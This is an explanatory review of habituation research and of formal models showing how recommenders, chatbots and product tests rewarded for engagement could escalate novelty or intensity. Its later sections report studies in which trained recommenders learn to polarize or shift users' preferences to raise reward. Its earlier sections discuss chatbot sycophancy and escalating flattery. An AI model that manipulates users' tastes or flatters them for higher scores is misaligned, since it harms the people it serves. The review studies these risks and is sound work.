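# Habituation and the escalation of novelty and intensity by systems rewarded for engagement or satisfaction

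## What habituation is and why it could push a system to escalate

Habituation is a decline in the response to a repeated stimulus, and the response recovers after a break. Someone who moves into a flat beside a railway line may notice every train in the first week and hardly any by the second month, then notice them again after a long holiday. Psychologists consider habituation one of the simplest forms of learning. *Habituation to pain*, a review of pain research, dates the first known scientific description of it to 1887.

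Habituation matters for software because many companies tune their systems to people's reactions. A video platform promotes whatever holds its viewers, and a chatbot's developer may train it towards replies that users rate highly. If people react less to things they have already met, a system tuned this way could drift towards newer or stronger material. The platform might promote more extreme videos, and the chatbot's compliments might grow warmer and its conversations more dramatic as users get used to the earlier ones. This prediction rests on several separate assumptions about people and machines, any of which may be false in a given case.

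### Terms for a fading response

The modern description of habituation dates from 1966, when the psychologists Thompson and Spencer listed nine features of it. *Characteristics of Habituation*, a Florida State University course handout, summarizes them. The response usually falls steeply at first and then levels off. It comes back if the stimulus stops for a while, and it fades faster when the stimulus is weak or frequent. In 2007 fourteen researchers met to review the list. Their paper, *Habituation revisited* (Rankin, Abrams and colleagues, 2009), kept most of it and added a tenth feature, which is that some of the effect can last for hours, days or weeks. Its definition excludes declines caused by tired muscles or dulled senses, so it covers the person by the railway, who can still hear the trains.

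Dishabituation is the return of a faded response after a different or stronger stimulus. Someone who has stopped noticing a clock's ticking hears it again for a minute or two after a door slams. The more often the door slams, the less it restores the response.

Sensitization is when a response grows with repetition. Frederick and Loewenstein (1999), in *Hedonic Adaptation*, give the example of a disliked roommate who becomes more irritating by the week. Redden (2015), in *Desire over Time*, defines satiation as the drop in enjoyment with repeated consumption, as when a person changes the radio station to avoid a song they once loved. Satiation mostly doesn't come from a full stomach, since people who can eat no more of the main course are still pleased to see dessert.

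Tolerance is the weakening of a drug's effect with repeated use, so that a larger dose is needed to produce the same effect. A regular coffee drinker, for example, finds that one cup no longer does much. Tolerance can be partly due to learned anticipation. Frederick and Loewenstein describe rats that received slowly rising doses of heroin and came to survive amounts that would have killed them at first. The same dose was often fatal when given at an unexpected hour or in a new place.

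Hedonic adaptation is the gradual return of pleasure or satisfaction towards a baseline after a lasting change. Lyubomirsky (2011) gives the example of a homeowner getting used to a new mansion, and adds that adaptation occurs only if the stimulus is constant or repeated.

Much of this literature relies on the idea of an adaptation level, the intensity of stimulus a person has become used to. The felt effect of a new stimulus is its intensity minus the adaptation level. Frederick and Loewenstein illustrate this with a week of varying amounts of something good, such as minutes of attention from one's spouse. After a run of three-minute days, five minutes on Tuesday feels like a gain of two. After twelve minutes on Wednesday, the adaptation level is six by Friday, so five minutes that day feels like a loss of one.

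Brickman and Campbell (1971), in *Hedonic Relativism and Planning the Good Society*, extended this idea from the perception of weights and lights to happiness, and called the result the hedonic treadmill. Luhmann and Intelisano (2018), in *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being*, explain that on their account every pleasure raises the standard for the next one, and only a constant stream of new positive stimuli could keep a person satisfied. Stasiuk, in *Hedonic Treadmill*, quotes Brickman and his colleagues on people condemned "to seek new levels of stimulation merely to maintain old levels of subjective pleasure". In this theory the person escalates the stimulation, whereas in the argument about software the supplier does.

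The original treadmill theory overstated how fully people adapt. Diener, Lucas and Scollon, in *Beyond the Hedonic Treadmill*, drew on surveys that followed the same Germans for years. Marriage raised people's life satisfaction only briefly, but people who lost a job or divorced reported lasting changes in theirs. Stasiuk generalizes that people adapt quickly, and more often completely, to good events, but slowly and sometimes only partially to bad ones. Adaptation to good events is the relevant kind for a business that provides pleasant stimuli.

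### Systems that select by a score

An optimizer is any process that selects outputs by a score. Examples include model training, ranking algorithms and product testing. In training, a developer has a model produce several replies to a request, gets a rating for each from people or from a second model that predicts people's ratings, and adjusts the first model to make highly rated kinds of reply more likely. A ranking algorithm estimates how likely a user is to click on each available video, or how long she will watch it, and puts the videos with the highest estimates at the top. In product testing, a company gives two versions of its app to different groups of users and keeps the version that brings more people back.

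These processes have very few mechanisms in common, and in product testing a team of people looking at a dashboard does much of the work. But each process produces alternatives, scores them and keeps those that score best. Any of them can end up with outputs that relieve boredom without a concept of boredom or any aim of relieving it.

The score may be a rating of satisfaction, such as a thumbs-up, or it may be engagement, which means measured use such as clicks, watch time, messages sent and return visits. Either is momentary if it covers only the reply, video or session just finished. A strong stimulus today raises the adaptation level and makes an ordinary one duller tomorrow, but a momentary score doesn't include that later effect. Formal models can address how a system would behave if its score did include it.

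### The argument in four links

The case for expecting escalation can be put as a chain:

1. The person's response to a repeated stimulus fades.
2. The score registers the fading.
3. The system can vary the novelty or the intensity of what it supplies.
4. The selection process can discover that doing so restores the score.

If any link fails, the argument stops there, though a system might still escalate for some other reason.

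It is well established that responses fade on average. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) collects measurements for the kind of content that recommender systems handle. In one, listeners' happiness with a song fell by 15 points on a 100-point scale between ten seconds and one minute in. These exposures are short, and averages hide differences between people. *Identifying the temporal profiles of hedonic decline* sorts people into those whose enjoyment falls steadily, those whose enjoyment drops early and fast, and those whose enjoyment stays flat. Habituation would not push a system to escalate for this last group.

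How quickly a reward loses its effect also depends on the kind of stimulus. In *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness*, Lloyd, Medina and colleagues (2014) place rewards on a continuum, from food and water for a deprived animal, which lose their effect slowly, to mere sights and sounds, which lose it quickly. They count smiles and praise among the rewards that lose their effect quickly, which would make flattery a good candidate for escalation, but the direct evidence they cite is weaker than this classification suggests. In a set of older studies, people whom an experimenter had praised before a task improved less in response to praise during it. Lloyd and colleagues concede that these studies can't show whether this was due to habituation or to a need for approval that had already been satisfied.

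Habituation pushes a system to escalate only if it affects the measure the system is optimized for. Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it again, and people can want something they no longer like. Someone may open an app forty times a day out of habit long after it stopped being fun, and a count of visits would not reveal the lost enjoyment. The count might even rise if the person searches more for something that still amuses them. Ratings can miss habituation for a different reason. A hired rater who sees one reply from a chatbot has no history with it, so her score cannot reflect how a user feels on receiving the hundredth compliment. Using simulations, Curmei and colleagues reach the related conclusion that once users' preferences change, measures of engagement and diversity may fail to show whether a recommender is serving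 them well.

The system must also be able to vary the stimulus. A meditation timer with a single bell can't escalate, but a platform can choose among millions of videos, and a language model can change its tone from one sentence to the next. Such a system can keep the response up by changing the kind of stimulus, which is novelty-chasing, or by raising the intensity over time, which is escalation. Novelty-chasing may become less effective if new stimuli restore a faded response less each time, as happens with dishabituation. Raising the intensity would then be the remaining option.

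Whether escalation works depends on how the person has adapted. Frederick and Loewenstein distinguish a shift in the adaptation level from desensitization. A man newly in prison barely cares whether his cell measures seven feet or nine. Once he is used to seven, nine would be a real improvement, because his neutral point has moved and he has become more sensitive to differences. A desensitized person hardly notices an increase, so escalation has much less effect on him. Escalation also has a ceiling, since an assistant that has already called a user's essay brilliant has few stronger words of praise left.

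Discovery is the least obvious requirement. A selection process can favor escalation only if rising intensity is among the alternatives and the score rewards it. A test between two fixed versions of an app will pick the more intense one if users respond to it more, but the increase stops there unless the company makes the winner its new baseline and tests again. If it does this every quarter, the product can escalate over the years even if no single version does.

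### Other ways to meet a fading response

Escalation is one response among several, and often not the best one for the user.

The simplest remedy for habituation is rest. Redden reports an experiment in which people ate the same macaroni and cheese once a week for five weeks without tiring of it. But rest is not always enough. People who had heard the chorus of a favorite song twenty times seemed to have recovered little of their liking for it three weeks later. A momentary score also penalizes rest, because a resting user generates no clicks.

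A system can also counter habituation by rotating among old stimuli, without making them stronger or adding new ones. Therapists who reward patients for progress often do this with what Lloyd and colleagues call reinforcer menus, switching among rewards so that patients don't tire of any one. Redden points out two drawbacks of variety. A person who leaves her favorite restaurant for the sake of variety usually goes to one she likes less. Variety also increases consumption, by more than 40 percent in one study of a four-course meal. That is bad for a dieter, but a similar increase in use would raise a system's engagement score.

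A supplier can also offer something whose value fades slowly or not at all. Frederick and Loewenstein observe that an average pizza still tastes good, and they suggest adding a constant to the usual formula to account for experiences that please without comparison to the last one. Useful things often keep their value too. For example, a correct answer to a tax question is worth about as much to the person asking as the correct answer she got last year. *Bored?*, an essay from ISSEP, a society of existential psychologists, reviews some evidence that people can also revive a stale pleasure by thinking about it differently, without a break or novelty.

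The supplier may also do nothing and lose the user, in which case habituation occurs without escalation. People lose interest in new toys, and advertisers have long known that an advertisement stops working after enough showings.

### What escalation can be mistaken for

Constant high intensity is the easiest thing to confuse with escalation. Researchers call a model's tendency to agree with, affirm or flatter the user more than is warranted sycophancy. An assistant that flatters the user as much in its first reply as in its thousandth is sycophantic but has not escalated, so evidence that chatbots flatter users does not show that they flatter more over time. Habituation research gives a reason to expect constant high intensity. According to Thompson and Spencer's list, responses to strong stimuli fade slowly and may not fade noticeably at all, so an optimizer could do well by starting at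 high intensity and staying there. This is unsettled, because Redden lists greater stimulus strength among the things that speed up satiation, while noting that habituation researchers hold the opposite.

A feed can also narrow to one topic without escalating. A person who watches one video about marathon running and then gets fifty more has a narrower feed, but the fiftieth video may be no more intense than the first. Escalation would mean a move from marathons to ultramarathons to people collapsing in the desert. Much of the dispute over YouTube's recommendations is about which of these patterns appears in the data.

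Escalation can also come from a user's growing interest. A teacher who gives a guitar student harder pieces each month because she asks for them is following her interest. Repetition alone can produce such interest, through what psychologists call the mere-exposure effect. Curmei and colleagues illustrate it with an imaginary user, Alice, who dislikes sports but comes to enjoy them after being shown them repeatedly. Alice and a habituated viewer can look alike in a platform's logs, since both end up with a larger dose than they began with. But if the dose were held constant, Alice's response would rise and the habituated viewer's would fall.

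## Models of the best response to a user who habituates

Formal models can show which schedule of stimuli would earn a supplier the most reward if it knew exactly how a user's response fades and recovers. The best schedule may be escalation, variety, rest or constant high intensity, depending on what the supplier is rewarded for and how the user adapts. The next section covers whether a real system would find that schedule by learning.

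### A worked example

The model below is an illustration with invented numbers, and nobody has fitted it to data. Each session has an intensity x between 0 and 100, which could stand for the warmth of a chatbot's compliments or the shock value of a video. The user has an adaptation level r, which starts at 0. The felt effect of a session is

g = x − r

and after the session the adaptation level rises by a fraction a of the felt effect:

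new r = r + a·g

With a = 0.2, what the user is used to moves a fifth of the way toward what she has just received. She quits for good once a session would give her a felt effect below 10.

If the supplier starts at the ceiling of 100 and stays there, the first session has a felt effect of 100, the second 80 and the third 64. The eleventh gives 10.7, but the twelfth would give 8.6, so the user leaves after 11 sessions. If the supplier instead starts at 10 and raises x by 2 each session, the adaptation level also rises by 2 each session. The felt effect is therefore 10 every time, and the user stays until x reaches 100 in session 46.

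The two schedules differ greatly in length but hardly at all in total felt effect, which is 457 for the ceiling and 460 for the slow climb. Every session raises r by 0.2 times g, so the total felt effect equals the total rise in r divided by 0.2. The slow climb takes r from 0 to 92, and the ceiling takes it to 91.4. Any other daily schedule that keeps the user as long as it can will give nearly the same total. The supplier can keep her while r is at most 90, and the last session can't push r above 92, so the total always falls between 450 and 460, and the schedule determines how many days it is spread over.

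A system rewarded for each session therefore gains a lot from slow escalation. The 46 sessions it gets are the most possible without days off, since each one must raise r by at least 2. A system rewarded for felt effect gains less than one percent from slow escalation, and if early results count more than late ones, it should start at the ceiling. Over the first 11 days, starting at the ceiling produces 457 units and slow escalation produces 110. A system rewarded only for the felt effect of the current session should always choose 100, whatever the user is used to.

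The gain from escalation also depends on how much room there is to escalate. With a ceiling of 20 instead of 100, the slow climb lasts 6 sessions and the constant maximum lasts 4. The speed of adaptation matters less to the comparison. If the user closes only a twentieth of the gap each time, both schedules last about four times as long, with 181 sessions for the slow climb and 45 for the constant maximum.

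### What a day off changes

On a day without a session x is 0, so the adaptation level falls by a fifth. If the user doesn't quit over a day off and the supplier offers an intensity of 20 every other day, the first session has a felt effect of 20, the second 16.8, and later ones settle at 11.1. That is above the quitting point, so the supplier never needs to raise the intensity. This schedule matches daily escalation's 46 sessions on day 91 and passes it on day 93. A company that judges a new feature on a one-month test would see only that the days off had halved the number of sessions.

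Rest removes the need to keep raising the intensity, but it gives the supplier no reason to keep the intensity low. With sessions every other day, an intensity of 100 settles at a felt effect of 55.6, five times that of an intensity of 20. A supplier paid by the session can also combine rest with escalation by raising the intensity to the ceiling, skipping a day, restarting at about 83 and raising it again. A day off removes a fifth of r, which is a larger amount when r is high, so one day off at that point allows nine more sessions.

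| Schedule | Sessions | Felt effect per session |
|---|---|---|
| 100 every day | 11, then the user quits | falls from 100 to 10.7 |
| Start at 10, add 2 a day | 46, then the user quits | 10 |
| 20 every other day | no limit | settles at 11.1 |
| 100 every other day | no limit | settles at 55.6 |
| Climb from about 83 to nearly 100, then a day off | no limit, nine days in ten | 10 |

These results depend on two generous assumptions. One is that r falls as quickly during rest as it rises during use. Recovery may be much slower, since Redden's listeners had regained little of their liking for an overplayed song after three weeks. If a day off lowered r by only a twentieth, the supplier would need an intensity of at least 48 on alternate days to keep the user.

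The other assumption is that the user doesn't mind the day off. Taken literally, the formula gives a felt effect of −r on a day off, when x is 0. In the schedule with an intensity of 20, that is −11.1, which cancels the pleasure of the session before. Someone who goes without her evening chat with a companion app may feel such a loss, but a score that covers only sessions would leave it out.

### Variety as a form of rest

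A supplier with two kinds of stimulus can give the user a break from one while offering the other. If each kind has its own adaptation level, alternating between them at an intensity of 20 gives a felt effect of 11.1 every day, without days off or escalation.

Computer scientists have studied this kind of rotation with bandits. A bandit is an algorithm that repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, and learns from the reward each pick brings. In the standard version an arm's average reward never changes. Leqi, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2021), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, let it fall with use and recover with rest. Each arm has a satiation level s, which starts at 0 and follows the rule

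new s = γ(s + u)

where u is 1 if the system has just picked the arm and 0 if it hasn't, and γ is the share of satiation that carries over to the next step. The full model also adds random noise. Picking the arm then pays

reward = b − λs

where b is the reward when fresh and λ is how strongly satiation hurts.

For example, a song with b = 3, γ = 0.5 and λ = 3 gives a reward of 3 on the first play. If it is played repeatedly, the reward falls to 1.5, then 0.75, and approaches zero. If two such songs alternate, the reward per play settles at 2, and with three songs in rotation it settles at about 2.6.

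Leqi and colleagues prove that when all the arms are alike and there is no noise, the best policy is to play them in a fixed rotation. A greedy policy, which always picks the arm with the highest immediate reward, produces the same rotation, so in this case a system can respond optimally to habituation without planning ahead.

The result fails when the arms differ. Suppose that item B gives a reward of 1.75 when fresh and item A gives 1, with γ = 0.5 and λ = 1. Over three steps, a greedy system plays B twice, for 1.75 and 1.25, and then earns 1 from either item, for a total of 4. Playing B, A and B again earns 1.75, 1 and 1.5, for a total of 4.25, because B partly recovers during the step spent on A. Planning a few steps ahead can avoid most of this loss. In a test with five arms and 30 steps, Leqi and colleagues needed 1,610 seconds to compute the best full schedule, while planning at most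 15 steps ahead took under two seconds and earned a similar reward.

Greedy choice can be much worse than this. Laforgue, Clerici and colleagues (2022) give an example with two arms in *A Last Switch Dependent Analysis of Satiation and Seasonality in Bandits*. The first arm gives a reward of 1 if it has rested for at least a round and almost nothing otherwise, and the second always gives 0. A greedy system picks the first arm every time and collects little more than 1 in total. Alternating collects 1 every second round, because picking the second arm lets the first one rest.

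Laforgue and colleagues also review earlier models in which an arm's reward depends on the time since its last use. In "recharging" bandits, the reward grows with waiting, but more and more slowly, and a greedy system that knows the rewards gets at least half of the best possible total. "Recovering" bandits allow other recovery curves. Duolingo, the language-learning app, has used a bandit with recovery to choose its reminder messages. Finding the best schedule is computationally intractable in general, but Laforgue and colleagues prove that repeating one well-chosen cycle comes close to the best total, and that the shortfall shrinks as the cycle gets longer.

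None of these bandits can escalate in the sense of the worked example, because in them a strong stimulus can't make a weak one duller. Playing one arm has no effect on the satiation of another. Leqi and colleagues call this a limitation, since a diner who is sick of one restaurant's pizza will probably avoid the pizzeria down the road too.

### Rising amounts under a budget

Economists have a longer tradition of models in which people do get used to higher levels. Baucells and Sarin (2007), in *Predicting Utility Under Satiation and Habituation*, combine an adaptation level r, which follows the same rule as in the worked example, with a shorter-lived satiation level y. The enjoyment of an amount x is

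v(y + x − r) − v(y)

where v turns amounts into pleasure, with diminishing returns to larger amounts. Satiation then changes according to

new y = γ(y + x − r)

If γ is 0 and v is a straight line, this reduces to the worked example. A consumer in the model might get used to better restaurants over the years (r) and be tired of sushi after eating it yesterday (y).

They model how someone should spread a fixed budget over a known number of periods. Without satiation or a moving adaptation level, the best plan is to consume the same amount each period. With satiation alone, it is to consume more at the beginning and end and a constant amount in between. With a moving adaptation level alone, the amounts should rise over time, provided the person starts out used to little. Consumption in one period raises the standard for every later period, so consuming later affects fewer periods, and consuming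 in the last period affects none.

When the model includes both effects and two goods, the best plan involves both variety and escalation. In one example, the consumer has 100 units to spend over ten periods and can have only one of the goods in each period. The best plan alternates between the goods while the amount grows from 3.8 units in the first period to 19.3 in each of the last two. This is perhaps the closest match in this literature to a feed that keeps changing topics while becoming more intense.

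The match is imperfect because the rising plan depends on the budget and the known end date. A warmer compliment doesn't use up a chatbot's budget, and an app has no planned last day. Baucells and Sarin expect the rise to be less steep when the end is uncertain. Impatience also works against the rise. *Consumption Habits and Humps* (Kraft, Munk and colleagues, 2016) finds that an impatient person without habits would consume less and less over a lifetime, while one who forms habits may do best with consumption that rises and later falls.

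A stronger tendency to adapt can call for less variety. Baucells and Sarin consider three equally good options, offered in fixed portions, and hold satiation constant. If the adaptation level moves by 1 percent of the gap or less in each period, the best plan rotates through all three options. At 5 percent it alternates between two, and at 10 percent or more it sticks to one. In this model people suffer when they go without something they are used to, so each new habit can make them worse off later. *Optimal consumption sequences under habit formation and satiation* (Egozcue, Dubra and Fuentes García, 2019) extends this to many goods and shows that when habit matters more than satiation, choosing the same good in every period can be best for certain forms of v.

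The best plan changes again if only the best moment counts. Baucells and Sarin calculate that 100 units produce the highest peak when the user gets 26 units, then nothing for several periods, then the other 74 at the end. The peak is 12, compared with 10 if all 100 units come at once. The early units create a craving, which builds during the long gap. Baucells and Sarin compare this to a short promotional stay at a luxury resort.

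### Building up within one session

Many scores cover a whole session instead of each moment in it, such as a star rating after a guided tour or a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation. Researchers in service design have worked out how to order a set of activities for a customer who adapts as she goes and partly forgets the early parts by the end. Roels (2019), in *Optimal Structure of Experiential Services*, gives a version with separate time steps. If utility is linear, remembered satisfaction after T steps is the sum of

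δ^(T − t) · (x − r)

over all steps t, where r follows the usual rule and δ, between 0 and 1, is the share of a memory that survives each step.

Das Gupta, Karmarkar and Roels (2016), in *The Design of Experiential Services with Acclimation and Memory Decay*, find that short experiences should build steadily to a peak, while long ones should follow a U shape, with high points at the start and end. Forgetting favors putting the best activity near the end, and adaptation favors a rising sequence, so either one alone leads to a steady build-up. Together they favor a steep climb at the very end, and a long experience can make that climb steeper by placing some of its strong activities at the start.

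Suppose a customer closes 90 percent of the gap at each step and her memory fades by 50 percent. For five activities with intensities from 1 to 5, the formula then gives 4, 3, 2, 1, 5 as the best order. She dislikes the slide from 4 to 1 but has forgotten most of it by the end, when the jump from 1 to 5 is still fresh. If she instead closes 20 percent of the gap at each step and her memory fades by 10 percent, a steady build-up remains best for up to 13 activities.

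Roels adds satiation to the model, using the same formulas as Baucells and Sarin. When satiation partly wears off between activities, the best order may have a weak activity in the middle as a break, which lowers satiation and provides a contrast for what follows. If satiation disappears at once or never wears off, a steady build-up is again best in most of the cases he solves.

The same chapter also covers suspense, which is more directly relevant to drama. The supplier controls how quickly the audience learns an uncertain outcome, such as who committed the murder, and the audience enjoys the prospect of changing its mind. If the audience forgets nothing, the best policy is to keep suspense constant and reveal the outcome only at the end, but with forgetting, suspense should grow towards the end. Drama may therefore escalate within a story because people remember endings best, even if nobody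 has tired of the earlier drama.

In later models, a steady build-up is not always the best order. Li, Dai and Qi (2021), in *A Theory of Interior Peaks*, observe that the best moment of a show often comes in the middle, as when Michael Jackson played "Billie Jean" second out of five songs at the 1993 Super Bowl. They show that this can be the best order if people forget the peak more slowly than everything else, and that a low point should then come directly before or after it. *The Engineering of Consumer Experiences Under Affect Assimilation and Quality Contrast* adds a carry-over of good mood from one activity to the next, which can justify putting the best activity first. The paper calibrates its model on films, books, tourist sights and restaurants, and finds both this carry-over and a contrast effect in all four.

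Roels assumes that customers stay until the end, as people at a concert or in a dentist's chair usually do. Someone using an app can leave during the slow middle, which makes a U-shaped sequence riskier. A rising sequence within each session implies that Tuesday's session should be stronger than Monday's only if the adaptation level carries over from one day to the next.

### Policies that suggest breaks

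If rest restores interest, a platform might do well to send its users away from time to time. Saig and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Learning to Suggest Breaks*, study this with equations that ecologists use for predators and their prey. The user's rate of visits, λ, plays the predator, and her interest, z, plays the prey. Visits use up interest, and when interest runs low, visits collapse until it grows back. The platform answers a share p of visits with a suggestion to take a break. The two quantities change at these rates:

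change in λ = −αλ + βzλ(1 − p)

change in z = γz(1 − z) − δzλ(1 − p)

Here α is how fast the habit of visiting fades by itself, β is how strongly good recommendations bring the user back, γ is how fast interest regrows, and δ is how fast content uses up that interest.

In the long run the visit rate settles down, and the share of breaks that makes it highest is

p = 1 − 2α/β

or zero if this is negative. Breaks therefore help only with users whom the recommendations attract strongly, at more than twice the rate at which the habit fades. If β is four times α, the platform should answer half of all visits with a break, and the visit rate is then a third higher than without breaks. If β is 2.5 times α, the best share is one in five and the gain is only 4 percent.

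These are gains in visits, and a visit counts even if the platform responds with a break. The amount of content served is λ(1 − p), which by the same equations always falls as p rises. In the example where visits rise by 33 percent, the content served drops by a third. In this model, a platform that earns money from each video shown would have no reason to suggest breaks, while one that reports visits to its investors would have a reason to.

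Saig and Rosenfeld tested their method on a million real film ratings, but they simulated how users would respond to breaks, using a version of their own equations. Visits rose by about 6 percent compared with never suggesting a break. A much cruder rule, which triggers a break once use passes a threshold, did almost as well when they picked the best threshold in hindsight. The test shows that the method works if people behave roughly as the model assumes, and they say that this assumption still needs checking. They also assume that long-term engagement is closely tied to well-being, but a user may visit more often because her breaks are well timed without being any better off.

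### When preferences themselves move

In the models so far, the user's basic tastes stay fixed while her response rises and falls. Curmei and colleagues, who gathered other researchers' measurements of fading enjoyment, also model changes in taste. They represent a user's preferences and each item as vectors in a space of features, such as how much sport or comedy an item contains. Ratings are high when the two vectors point in the same direction and low when they point in opposite directions.

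Under mere exposure, each item the user sees moves their preferences a fixed fraction of the way towards it. A recommender that always shows the item with the highest predicted rating ends up repeating one item, and the user comes to like it. Repetition is then a good strategy, since the user does not get bored.

In Curmei and colleagues' model of hedonic adaptation, preferences drift a fixed fraction of the way back towards the user's own baseline, whatever the system shows. The system therefore gains nothing by showing stronger items to offset adaptation. In the worked example, by contrast, each stimulus changes the standard for the next one.

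A third model, by Curmei and colleagues, comes closer to the idea of an adaptation level. It is based on operant conditioning, which is learning from reward and disappointment. The user compares each item with a running average of her past ratings, and her preferences move towards items that beat the average and away from items that fall short. If the recommender always picks the top item, her interest rises and falls in cycles. She grows keener, her expectations catch up, a small disappointment sets off a decline, and she loses interest until something new surprises her. Curmei and colleagues say they know of no evidence for such cycles in the psychological literature.

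Preferences stay within limits in all three models. Curmei and colleagues use this property to criticize earlier work that predicted radicalization by recommenders. In one of those earlier models, repeated recommendations make interest in a topic grow without bound, which they consider implausible for real people. A prediction of endless escalation may therefore result from the modeler's choice of equations.

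They also design a recommender that avoids the usual trade-off between engagement and diversity. It detects which way a user's preferences are moving and recommends only items that lie further in that direction. When exposure shapes tastes, this raises both measures, because the system moves the user's preferences around the space of items. On a dashboard this would look like healthy variety, although the system produced it by changing what the user likes.

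### Which assumptions favor which policy

The table lists the conditions under which each policy comes out best in these models.

| Assumptions | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Only the felt effect of the current session counts | Constant maximum |
| Sessions count, all stimuli share one adaptation level, the user quits when bored, and days off are not an option | Slow escalation |
| There is a fixed total to give out by a known end date, and the user adapts to what she gets | Rising amounts |
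| Each kind of stimulus fades and recovers separately | Variety |
| The response recovers during absence, the user comes back, and the score covers a long period | Rest, at low or high intensity |
| The user adapts strongly and suffers when she goes without | The same thing every time |
| Repeated exposure makes the user like something more | Repetition |

For a platform or an assistant with a lot of different material, the choice between variety and escalation depends mostly on how far adaptation spreads from one kind of stimulus to another. A chatbot might praise a user's essay on Monday, her cooking on Tuesday and her patience with her children on Wednesday. If she gets used to each kind of praise separately, the chatbot can rotate among them for months at the same warmth. If she gets used to praise in general, changing the subject doesn't lower the adaptation level, and the chatbot has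 to become warmer or pause. Real cases probably lie in between, and the models can't determine where, because the degree of spread is one of their assumptions.

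## How a system could come to escalate without being told to

A supplier that knew exactly how the user adapts would choose the schedules above. Real systems start without that information, and usually nobody instructs them to raise the intensity. Escalation could still come from four sources: an algorithm that takes only the next response into account, an algorithm trained on long series of sessions, a company that tests versions of its product, and many creators competing for the same audience.

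### Following the best recent response

A bandit algorithm that chooses among several intensities and counts only the current response might escalate without any planning. As the response to the current level fades, the algorithm lowers its estimate for that level. When it tries the next level up, it gets a better response, so it moves there until that response fades too.

This gradual climb requires the best level to move, which happens if people dislike stimuli far beyond what they are used to, as many people would dislike gushing praise from a stranger. Fading alone doesn't produce the climb. In the worked example, a short-sighted learner would find the ceiling and stay there whether or not the user adapted.

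Suppose a user's adaptation level starts at 0, her response is strongest when the intensity is 20 points above that level, and each session moves the level a fifth of the way toward the session's intensity. The best intensity for the first session is 20. If each session uses the best intensity, her adaptation level rises by 4 points per session, so the best intensity also rises by 4 and reaches 100 in session 21. An algorithm that only follows the best recent response will therefore raise the intensity from 20 to 100.

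The algorithm needs recent evidence to escalate in this way. If it averages over a year of data, users' earlier enthusiasm for mild stimuli keeps its estimates for those stimuli high. If it pools data from all its users, and newcomers keep replacing those who leave, the average adaptation level hardly changes and the algorithm settles on one intensity. This kind of escalation is therefore more likely in a system that keeps recent records for each person and regularly tries slightly different levels.

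A recommender can change its users' tastes even if its algorithm treats those tastes as fixed. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) analyzes a bandit algorithm of this kind, whose users' tastes drift towards whatever it recommends. Under certain conditions the algorithm still learns what people like, but the less it experiments with other options, the more it can polarize their tastes. These users grow fonder of what they see, which is the reverse of habituation, so the result only indirectly supports the idea that such systems escalate intensity.

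### Training over a long horizon

Reinforcement learning methods train a system to make the choices that earn the most reward over a series of steps. The horizon is the number of steps that count. With a long horizon, a choice that earns little reward now can lead to more later by changing the user.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example. Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy videos, so the system loses 100 points for showing him the first one. But that video turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and the system gains 100 points for each later one. If the system scores each video by Bob's preferences at the time and adds up the scores, the highest-scoring policy over three or more steps is to convert him, because his original wishes count only at the first step.

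In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) tested whether a standard learning algorithm would find such a policy. They say that a recommender exploits user tampering if it makes a recommendation that the same training would not have produced in a world where recommendations don't change people's preferences.

In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, each user receives 30 political articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40 percent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 percent chance of clicking on each of the other two kinds. Right-wing articles make her more likely to click on left-wing ones, up to a limit of 75 percent. This rule is loosely based on evidence that exposure to opposing views can harden people's opinions.

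The algorithm spent roughly the first quarter of the series identifying which side a user was on. In the second quarter it mostly showed left-wing users right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked, and in the second half it earned its reward by showing them left-wing ones. It did the reverse with right-wing users and showed centrists what they already liked. It also used this strategy on users who were not in its training data.

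The tampering policy earned about as much reward as a crude rule that recommends at random for the first ten articles and then sticks to the source with the best record. Yet the algorithm kept learning the tampering policy when Kasirzadeh and Evans retrained it several times.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) simulated a more gradual change. The simulated users slowly adopt tastes that they expect the recommender to satisfy. Some tastes also make users more predictable and therefore easier to engage. The table compares three recommenders by the engagement they earned and by how much users with their original tastes would have valued the same recommendations.

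| Recommender | Engagement | Value by original tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Long horizon, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 |

The long-horizon recommender gathered users around a single taste. The short-sighted one pushed them in the same direction, but less strongly.

Both simulations show that ordinary training can find a way to increase reward by changing users, if the simulated world contains one. They can't show how common such opportunities are, because Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote the polarization rule themselves, and Carroll and colleagues (2022) say they chose a setup in which the incentive would have an effect. Neither simulation includes habituation. The same kind of training could find the slow climb in intensity with users like the one in the worked example, if the system receives reward for each session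 and the training covers whole histories of use, some of which happen to contain rising intensity.

### Choosing between versions of a product

A/B tests, which compare versions of a product, usually last a few weeks or months, and people often respond strongly to anything new in its first days. Experimenters call this the novelty effect.

*Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes a test on Microsoft's news page, msn.com, in which a button that opened the Mail app replaced one that led to the Outlook.com website. Clicks on the button rose by 28 percent and clicks on the whole page by 4.7 percent, but the difference shrank quickly from day to day. Sadeghi and colleagues think that people kept clicking because they expected the old website and were confused. Microsoft ended the test early to avoid annoying users. A burst of clicks after a change may therefore come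 from confusion rather than pleasure in something new.

To measure how an effect changes, Sadeghi and colleagues compute

(T now − T at first) − (C now − C at first)

where T is the average for users with the new version and C the average for users with the old one. Subtracting the second bracket removes changes that affect everyone, such as a holiday. If the new version starts with an advantage, a negative result means that the advantage is wearing off, and they usually recommend running the test for longer. Many teams don't think to check. *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (2018) reports many tests with novelty effects, most of which came as a complete surprise to the people running them.

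Suppose each of ten redesigns wins its test with a 3 percent gain that later disappears. The company will have recorded gains that compound to 34 percent, but use will be the same as before the first redesign. The company will also have a continuing reason to redesign. This is novelty-chasing and need not involve rising intensity, since a calmer page might produce the same burst of interest as a louder one.

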